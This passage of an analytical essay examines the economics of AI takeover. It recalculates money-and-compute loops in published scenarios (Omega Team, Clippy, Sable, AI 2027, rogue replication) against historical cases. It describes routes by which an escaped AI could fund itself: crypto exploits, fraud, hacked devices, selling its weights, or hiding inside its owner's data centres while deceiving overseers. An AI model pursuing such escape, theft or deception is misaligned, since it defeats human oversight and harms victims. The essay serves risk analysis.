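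Competition has also started to affect this loop. Anthropic's quarterly growth fell from 144% to 47%, and price cuts and discounts reduced its third-quarter revenue by about $600 million. But the last step of the loop may be getting stronger. Rijo quotes a warning in the share-sale documents that Anthropic may "imminently" meet its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI.

### The four cases compared

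The cycle times in this table are rough estimates.

| Case | What grew | Annual growth | Cycle time | Limiting factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medallion, 1988–2018 | Money left in the fund, before fees (hypothetical) | 63% | About a day | Size of markets |
| Medallion, 2007–2026 | The fund itself | Less than 3% | About a day | Owners paid out profits to keep it small |
| LTCM, 1995–1997 | Money left in the fund, after fees | Just over 30%, then a loss of about 90% in 1998 | Weeks to months | Debt, and positions too large to sell |
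| East India Company, 1764–1818 | Revenue | 2.8% | A year for taxes, several years for a war | Debt, territory and later the British government |
| OpenAI, 2025–2026 | Revenue | 160% | Months for a model, a year or more for a data centre | Losses that investors must cover |
| Anthropic, 2025–2026 | Revenue | About 1,100% | Months for a model, a year or more for a data centre | Supply of cheap compute, competition |

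A short cycle did not guarantee fast growth. Medallion's cycle was perhaps a hundred times shorter than an AI company's, but it gained very little per cycle. The AI developers grew fastest because they were selling a new product to a huge market and investors were willing to fund their expansion in advance.

### Which limits AI would remove

An AI system has some advantages that none of these organisations had when they started. It can copy itself in minutes, work without rest and do some tasks much faster than people. The East India Company had to recruit and train every soldier, and an AI developer may take months to hire a good engineer. Copying would help most where a shortage of skilled people limits growth.

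Running a thousand copies of a good trading system would not have removed Medallion's main limit, because the copies would probably find many of the same trades and compete for them. An AI trader could reach the limit sooner, though. A trader who starts with $100,000 and earns 63.3% a year needs more than 23 years to reach $10 billion. An AI that fitted five years of that growth into each year would need less than five years. It would then face the same choice as Simons, unless it found other profitable markets.

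A windfall can bring in money faster than compounding. The hackers who robbed Binance in October 2026 took about as much in 20 minutes as the Medallion fund held after 19 years, though the stolen money was much harder to spend.

A failure like LTCM's could be a particular danger for copies of one AI system. The fund had more than 60,000 trades across many countries, but most depended on the same kind of bet. Its lenders had flawed risk models too, so they did not stop it from borrowing so much. Copies of one model may share a mistake that looks harmless until they all make it at once. If rival firms use similar models, they might also try to sell at the same moment.

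Faster thinking does not speed up harvests or the construction of data centres. The Company could collect the land tax from a harvest only once, and even xAI needed months to build Colossus 2. Money can shorten such waits. Anthropic paid extra for short-term compute, and largely because of this, its adjusted operating margin fell from 19% to 15%. A criminal operation that is barely breaking even could not afford that.

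The law can slow these loops or speed them up. Governments eventually restricted the East India Company, but legal protection also lets companies borrow, sign contracts and sell shares. An AI system acting alone would struggle to do any of these things. OpenAI can keep expanding while it earns 60 cents for each dollar it spent in the previous quarter, because investors expect later profits. If a criminal gang had the same ratio and no investors, its spending would shrink by 40% every quarter.

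### Taking over what already exists

An actor might also gain power without growing much first. In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Daniel Kokotajlo uses three conquerors of the early sixteenth century to argue that a group can succeed at conquest without having more power than the rest of the world combined. In his view, it therefore doesn't have to start out very powerful or outgrow everyone else for a while.

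Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, recruited local enemies of the Aztecs, and had conquered the Aztec capital by 1521. Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor with fewer than 200 men, then used the emperor's authority. Acting for Portugal, Afonso de Albuquerque seized important Indian Ocean trading ports that already had merchants and customs duties. None of the three first built a force larger than their opponents' armies. Kokotajlo argues that moderate advantages in technology and strategy were enough for these conquests, so an AI system might not need an overwhelming lead.

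The main objection is that disease explains much of Cortés's and Pizarro's success. Macmillan's *Spaniards Conquer Indian Empires* describes how smallpox killed thousands of people in the Aztec capital and badly weakened its army. Kokotajlo replies that disease did not help Afonso, and that the argument holds even if Cortés and Pizarro could not have won without it. But critics point out that Afonso took trading ports, not whole civilisations, which is what one would expect if disease explains the difference. They add that successful military campaigns are common in history, so one more is weak evidence about AI.

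Another weakness is that the three examples are all famous successes, so they do not show how often small expeditions failed. Kokotajlo acknowledges not being a historian and says that one set of historical cases proves nothing about AI. Kokotajlo later read history books, but they did not change his overall view.

Bengal is a useful further test because the Company defeated its ruler without relying on an epidemic. Roy quotes a historian who called Plassey "a transaction, not a battle", referring to the Company's deals with local elites. The Company then took over a working tax system and the landlords who ran it. This supports Kokotajlo's claim that a small force can gain a lot by capturing institutions. It also suggests that growth after the takeover can be slow, since British revenue took another 36 years to rise from £3 million to £8 million.

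Conquerors can also lose control of the institutions they capture. After the conquest, Cortés was probably the richest man in the Americas, but the Spanish crown then curtailed his power, according to Christianity Today's *Hernando Cortés*. For an AI system, taking over a cloud company would be like a windfall, because it would get the company's chips, accounts and staff without having to buy or hire them. But it would keep them only while the staff, customers and authorities were deceived or willing to cooperate.

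### Growing while falling behind

The Company came to dominate India while growing less than 3% a year, because its rivals were shrinking. British territories collected about a third of all state revenue in India in 1800 and 62% by 1853. An AI operation today would be competing with companies whose compute grows about 3.5-fold a year, so it might grow very fast and still fall further behind.

If an operation grows by a factor g each year and the leading companies grow by a factor h, its size relative to theirs changes by

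g / h

each year. This table gives the results after five years for operations that all start at size 1, with h at 3.5.

| Growth per year | Size after five years | Size relative to the leaders, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| 1.63-fold, like money left in Medallion | 12 | 2% |
| 2-fold | 32 | 6% |
| 3.5-fold | 525 | 100% |
| 5-fold | 3,125 | 595% |

After five years, an operation that doubles every year would be 32 times its original size, but its size relative to the leaders would have fallen by 94%. These figures assume that a dollar buys the same amount of compute each year. If chips become cheaper, the operation's compute will grow faster than its income.

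Similarly, OpenAI's revenue grew 2.6-fold in a year, but its share of the combined revenue of the two largest AI developers fell from about 74% to 37%, because Anthropic's revenue grew 12-fold. The two companies use different accounting methods, which affects the exact shares but not the finding that OpenAI's share fell.

Catching up takes a long time even for an operation that grows faster than the leaders. Suppose it starts with 12,000 B200s, about as many as $1 billion rents for a year, while a leading company has 525,000. It would need more than ten years to catch up if it grew fivefold a year, and about three and a half if it grew tenfold.

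Keeping pace with the leaders is even harder when cashing out is slow. A thief who waits a year to sell stolen coins would need a gain of 3.75 per turn, well above the earlier estimates of 1.2 to 2.6.

Relative size matters most in direct competition, such as bidding for scarce chips, and much less against a target that doesn't improve, such as an old smart contract that nobody can fix. An operation could fall behind every AI company and still be able to rob more of those contracts each year.

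A chip shortage or a new law could also slow the leaders' growth. If it fell from 3.5-fold to 1.5-fold a year, an operation growing at Medallion's 63% a year would go from losing more than half its size relative to theirs each year to gaining about 9%.

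## How published takeover scenarios treat the money and compute steps

Several writers have described step by step how an AI system, or the people who control one, might take over the world. In most of these scenarios the AI soon needs more computing power than it has. Two of them give enough figures to recalculate the compute step with real prices, losses and delays. One is about a secret team inside a lawful company, and the other about an AI acting alone.

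### The Omega Team's online piecework

Nautilus' *The Last Invention of Man*, an excerpt from the physicist Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0* (2017), describes the Omega Team and its AI, Prometheus. Prometheus is very good at programming AI systems and mediocre at most other things. The team puts it to work on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks such as transcribing recordings. Prometheus writes a simple program for each type of task it can handle, and the team runs these programs on rented Amazon servers. Each dollar of server time earns more than $2. Customers pay after about eight hours, and the team reinvests the money at once.

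That is a loop gain of 2 with an eight-hour cycle, so their money grows eightfold a day. Within the weekend they reach a capacity limit of about $1 million in daily profit, beyond which they would attract attention. Tegmark gives no starting sum, but $10,000 would be enough to reach that limit in time. After five cycles, or 40 hours, it would become $320,000, and using that amount in each of the day's three cycles would earn nearly $1 million a day.

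The limit looks too high. Making a profit of $1 million a day at this gain means taking in $2 million a day. The Omegas have thousands of accounts in false names. If there are 5,000, each has to take in $400 a day, which at $10 an hour is 40 hours of human work. If each account did a believable eight hours, the profit would be about $200,000 a day.

The eight-hour payment time is also optimistic. If customers took a week to pay, making a profit of $200,000 a day would mean covering $1.4 million in server bills before their money arrived. Growing $10,000 to $1.4 million would take about seven weeks, or more than eight if Amazon closed some accounts and kept a tenth of the income.

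The Omegas then start a media company that sells animated series made by Prometheus. Its revenue reaches $10 million a day within a month and $100 million a day after three months. Because the business is lawful, it loses little in turning revenue into usable money, though small payments are expensive to process. An episode costs 49 cents, and a card processor that charged 30 cents plus 2.9% per payment would keep almost two thirds of that. Selling ten episodes at a time would cut the fee to 9%.

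Growing tenfold in two months is extremely fast. At the pace of Anthropic's revenue growth up to the third quarter of 2026, it would take about 11 months. With that pace and the slower start, the Omegas would reach $100 million a day after about 14 months instead of three. Realistic losses and delays would slow their loop a lot but not stop it.

The plan in Max Tegmark's *Life 3.0* works only because nobody else has an AI like Prometheus. In a footnote, Tegmark expects it to work even better as the digital economy grows. That may be true for a team with a monopoly, but not if rivals could rent a similar model and undercut its prices.

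### Clippy's stolen coins

Gwern's 2022 short story *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World* is about an AI system called Clippy that escapes from a training run by copying its 50 terabytes of weights to a hacked server. Clippy finds an error in the code of a new cryptocurrency worth "a few billion" dollars, uses it to create more than 20% extra coins, and sells them. By the next day it is renting all the cloud computing it can get. It has several hundred million dollars and spends $50 million an hour.

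Gwern takes the obstacles more seriously than most authors do. Clippy, the AI in the story, passes identity checks with stolen credentials, including some from people it paid to hack themselves. Cloud companies limit how much a new account can rent, so Clippy uses a fake human face to talk to their sales staff by video.

The sale of the coins is less realistic. Suppose the cryptocurrency is worth $3 billion and the extra coins are worth $600 million on paper. If the pools that trade it hold $100 million on each side, selling all the extra coins would bring in only about $86 million, because the price would collapse as Clippy sold. Clippy would then have to turn the proceeds into spendable money. At the rates estimated for the Bybit theft, it would have about $15 million to $21 million after two months, and $34 million to $75 million after a year.

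The rental market could not supply the compute either. At late-2026 prices, $50 million an hour would rent more than 5 million B200s, ten times as many as Colossus 2 could power. Running one copy of a 50-terabyte model takes at least 278 B200s, which would cost about $2,650 an hour. The money available after two months would pay for a single copy for 8 to 11 months. Chips may be far cheaper in the unspecified year when the story takes place, but that would not make Clippy's coins easier to sell.

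The money loop therefore fails on the story's timetable. But Clippy mainly uses the rented chips to search for software flaws, and it finds one in Linux that lets it take control of a billion devices without paying for them.

The devices would be much less useful than they sound. Systems engineers consulted for a different scenario expected a large AI to run about 1,000 times less efficiently on a network of hacked consumer machines than on data-centre chips. If each device can do 10 trillion operations a second, a billion of them would match only about 10,000 H100s. Renting that many H100s would cost roughly $260 million a year, more than three times the most that Clippy could expect to keep from its theft. A slower version of the story could therefore work with stolen compute, but only if a single flaw really gave access to a billion devices and their owners took months to fix it. In the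 story, people identify the network of hacked devices within days and start shutting down parts of the internet.

### Stories with fewer figures

The other scenarios cover money more briefly. In one, a company called Magma trains a language model to maximise the profit of a small firm. Hacking a small Nigerian bank earns the model more than anything it has tried, so it hacks several more. To get around a limit on its internet traffic, it breaks into a data centre in Montana, deletes the jobs running there and starts a copy of itself. The copy attacks American banks with ransomware, and another copy in China trades shares.

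The story gives no sums, so nobody can calculate its loop gain. Magma notices something odd 20 hours after the first hack and has the original model switched off a couple of hours later. It needs about eight more hours to persuade the government to shut down the Montana site, and by then there are copies in Iran, China and Europe. The slow official response is believable, but deleting every job in a commercial data centre is a poor way to hide because the customers would complain at once.

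Four short scenarios concern GPT2030++, a hypothetical system with superhuman hacking skills. In one, a user leaves it collecting facts about physics for weeks, and it breaks into small data centres to collect them faster. On the author's assumptions, it needs about 1,000 H100s to run 2,500 copies of itself. Renting these would cost about $26 million a year, but the system steals them, so the scenario has no step for making money. In another, companies hand more and more decisions to AI systems because this is profitable, until one system eliminates its owner's competitors. The other two involve a runaway computer virus and a terrorist group, and neither needs a resource loop. The author thought there was a 3% to 20% chance that something like each scenario was possible.

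*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, tells the story of Sable, an AI trained by a company called Galvanic. Sable begins with a great deal of compute. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* quotes a passage in which it works on maths problems for 16 hours on 200,000 GPUs. According to SuperSummary's study guide to the book, Sable then steals its own weights and gets 2,000 GPUs through some mix of cryptocurrency theft, bank fraud, blackmail and diverted server capacity.

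This is much less than Clippy needs. Renting 2,000 H100s costs about $4.2 million a month. A thief who kept only 17% to 25% of the stolen money would have to steal between $17 million and $25 million a month to pay for them, and North Korea's FaceStealer campaign took about $22 million. Sable could therefore still pay for the rental after realistic losses, although it might start two months late. Sable's income from theft also doesn't have to grow, because Sable secretly replaces the weights of Sable-mini, a smaller model that Galvanic is about to release, and from then on Galvanic's customers pay to run a model that Sable designed.

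AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, that builds giant data centres and uses its AI systems to speed up AI research. The AI systems get their compute from OpenBrain and gradually sideline the people in charge. The only resource loop is the lawful one in which the company and its investors pay for chips.

One reader wrote a more chaotic version of AI 2027, *AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline*, in which AI systems spread outside anyone's control after a developer publishes the weights of a capable model. About 100,000 copies are running by November 2026 and about a million by April 2027. About 70% of the first 100,000 exist to earn money, which they mostly spend on more compute.

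Tenfold growth in five months means multiplying by about 1.6 each month. If 100 copies shared a server with eight B200s, each would have to earn about $18 a day to cover the rent and about $29 to grow at that rate. Those are small sums for a person, but nobody has shown that current models can earn them reliably. The first date in the story has passed, and Sourbut's 2026 review of rogue AI activity still treated full escape as hypothetical.

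This table marks whether each scenario states a step, only implies it or leaves it out.

| Scenario | Starting edge | Source of money | Loss at cash-out | Source of compute | Time per turn | Resistance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omega Team | Programming AI (stated) | Online tasks, then films (stated) | Absent | Rented servers, later its own data centres (stated) | 8 hours at first (stated) | Business and political elites, without success (stated) |
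| Clippy | Hacking (stated) | Newly created coins, then a theft (stated) | Some, with no figure (implied) | Rented chips, then a billion hacked devices (stated) | About a day (implied) | Traders, then governments (stated) |
| Magma's model | Hacking and manipulation (stated) | Banks, ransomware, trading (stated) | Absent | Hacked data centres, then help from governments (stated) | Hours to a day (implied) | Magma and the US government (stated) |
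| GPT2030++, physics facts | Hacking and fast thinking (stated) | Absent | Absent | Hacked data centres or home computers (stated) | Absent | People who would shut it down (implied) |
| Sable | Reasoning and hacking (implied) | Theft, fraud or blackmail (stated) | Absent | 2,000 GPUs, then Galvanic's customers (stated) | Absent | Galvanic's safeguards, which fail (stated) |
| *AI 2027* | AI research (stated) | OpenBrain and its investors (implied) | Absent | OpenBrain's data centres (stated) | Months (implied) | Human overseers, increasingly sidelined (stated) |
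| *Rogue Replication Timeline* | Self-copying (stated) | Legal and illegal work (stated) | A cut for the people who launched the AIs, with no figure (stated) | Rented servers (stated) | Absent | Governments, AI companies, identity checks (stated) |

None of the seven gives a percentage for the loss at cash-out.

### When the owner supplies the compute

An AI that already runs on its developer's chips doesn't need to earn or steal anything to get started. *AI 2027* works this way, and so does the story of an AI called U3, which *What if Agent-4 breaks out* compares with the story of Clippy. U3 has copies on the internet, but it improves itself mainly on its developer's computers. The plausibility of these stories depends on whether the developer would notice what the AI was doing, so weak returns from hacking or slow cash-out are no objection to them.

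The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 makes this route more believable. On the ChinaTalk podcast episode *Cyber Apocalypse Now*, the security researcher Joshua Saxe explained that the kind of training OpenAI was doing runs thousands of copies of a model in parallel. The agents had all that compute before they broke out. Supervision may also have been weak, since a source cited in Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* said that monitoring systems had been disconnected in some earlier tests.

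Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, an essay by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, explains why an owner's chips could be enough. Training an AI takes far more computing than running it. Karnofsky assumes that the first human-level system takes 10³⁰ operations to train and 10¹⁴ operations a second to run. The chips that trained it could then run

10³⁰ / 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds

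of work, or about 300 million copies for a year. That is 5% to 10% of the world's working-age population. They need not be cleverer than people, Karnofsky argues, because a population that large could win by numbers if it worked together. It could also earn money and rent more hardware.

On these assumptions, a copy needs about a tenth of an H100, and renting that share costs 30 cents an hour. If the copy did work worth even $1 an hour, it would earn more than three times its cost. A real human-level AI could therefore have a very high loop gain, at least at first. But hundreds of millions of new workers would push down the price of the work they can do, and many of them would duplicate each other's research.

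The number of copies depends on the size of the training run and on who controls the chips. The same calculation for Grok 4, which took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train, gives about 160,000 copies running for a year. An escaped AI with 1,000 H100s could run only about 10,000 copies of Karnofsky's system.

### Starting from a small foothold

Karnofsky also considers a world that deliberately runs very few AI systems. The researcher Carl Shulman describes such a world as having "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". A single AI could break into a few servers, recruit some human allies and start earning money. The operation might look to outsiders like a group of people renting servers for a trading business.

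This argument is strongest where advanced AI is scarce, because an escaped system would have few competitors. It could then keep most of the profit from its skills and rent plenty of computing power. In late 2026, however, advanced AI is widely available, and a small operation has to compete with companies that have similar models and cheaper chips.

Fraud might be a better source of income than trading. According to Longterm Wiki, METR analysed business email scams, in which criminals pose as a supplier or a boss and ask for a payment. METR estimated that capturing 5% of this market would bring in hundreds of millions of dollars a year, and found no decisive barrier to rogue AI systems multiplying to thousands or even millions of human equivalents. If such an operation took $300 million a year and kept half, it could use that half to rent about 5,800 H100s continuously. That would be a serious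 operation, but it would have only about 3% of the GPUs that Sable started with. It would also have to compete with experienced criminals, who could use AI too.

### An AI that sells itself

An escaped AI has its own weights, an asset that an ordinary thief lacks. In *Rogue AGI Embodies Valuable Intellectual Property*, which draws on interviews with Shulman, Mark Xu compares such an AI to an employee who leaves a trillion-dollar hedge fund with $100 million. Even if the employee's money doubled relative to the fund's every year, it would take 13 years to catch up. But an employee who knows the fund's trading strategies has something worth much more than $100 million.

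Xu gives the example of an AI called Alice that cost $1 trillion to train. Xu assumes that a monopoly on Alice is worth $1 trillion to $3 trillion, that a second seller would halve the total profit, and that a rival company that bought the weights could expect 10% to 50% of the market. Xu concludes that the weights are worth between $50 billion and $1.5 trillion to the rival. The lower figure follows from these assumptions, but the upper one should be $750 billion ($3 trillion × 0.5 × 0.5).

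For a model that cost $500 million to train, about the price of a recent frontier training run, the same assumptions give $25 million to $375 million. That is much less than Xu's figures, but it would still give a rogue AI a good start. The buyer could also provide computing time instead of money, which would avoid the problem of cashing out.

A sale of the weights is still a one-time gain rather than a steady income, because a buyer that has them has no reason to pay again. Each further sale makes the weights worth less, and their price would also fall quickly as open-weight models caught up. Someone other than the AI may also get the money. In the *Rogue Replication Timeline*, a cloud provider works out what its unidentified customers are running, copies the weights from its own servers and sells access to them.

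### How much a story can prove

Yudkowsky and Soares do not present Sable's story as a forecast. On the book's website, in *Why did you have Sable’s expansion phase go that way?*, they explain that they chose an especially slow and comprehensible version and wanted to show how many options an escaped AI would have. On another page, *Why did you pick this setup?*, they argue that any exact path is probably wrong, but that many paths lead to the same end. By the same reasoning, if somebody proves that Clippy could not have sold its coins, a defender can reply that a system that clever would have noticed the problem and done something else.

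That reply is reasonable if the routes to power are independent, since several routes that are each unlikely to work can together give an AI a good chance. But the routes in these stories are often not independent. If they all required a large amount of compute outside the developer's control, and the AI had a 30% chance of getting it, its overall chance could not exceed 30%, however many ways it had to earn the money. The reply is much stronger for making money, which can be done in many ways, than for getting tens of thousands of linked chips.

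Critics think the stories make weak arguments look strong. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* criticizes Yudkowsky and Soares for relying on parables and vague theory where readers would expect evidence, and notes that a third of their book is fiction. Leonardo Impett's review of *Life 3.0*, *Prometheus Wired*, treats the Omega story as one of the "fancies" that popular science writers like to reel off. Each added detail makes a story easier to picture but less likely to be true. A plan with six steps, each with an 80% chance of working, has only a 26% chance of working overall. In *Resources for Part II*, Yudkowsky and Soares themselves warn readers not to get too fixated on one narrative.

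The best objection may be a joke from 2014, when the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Request for concrete AI takeover mechanisms* asked the public for takeover ideas. One reader called the exercise an "underpants gnomes" story, after a cartoon in which the gnomes' business plan has no middle step. Another imagined an AI in 1920 that earns money by doing arithmetic over the telephone. Because no human can compete, it ends up doing the accounts of every big company and takes over the world, whereas in reality everyone got calculators.

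The joke works because the imaginary AI has today's technology while the rest of the world stays in 1920. The Omegas have the same advantage over their competitors. But the joke doesn't rule out a takeover by an AI with a large lead, and it has little bearing on an AI that already controls its owner's data centres.

In the same discussion, somebody suggested that an AI could lawfully and patiently build a company like Google, without a dramatic theft. Others replied that competition law would stop it, and that Google probably owned only 2% to 4% of the world's servers. Although they meant that share to sound small, it is far more than any thief in these scenarios could rent with the money left after cashing out.
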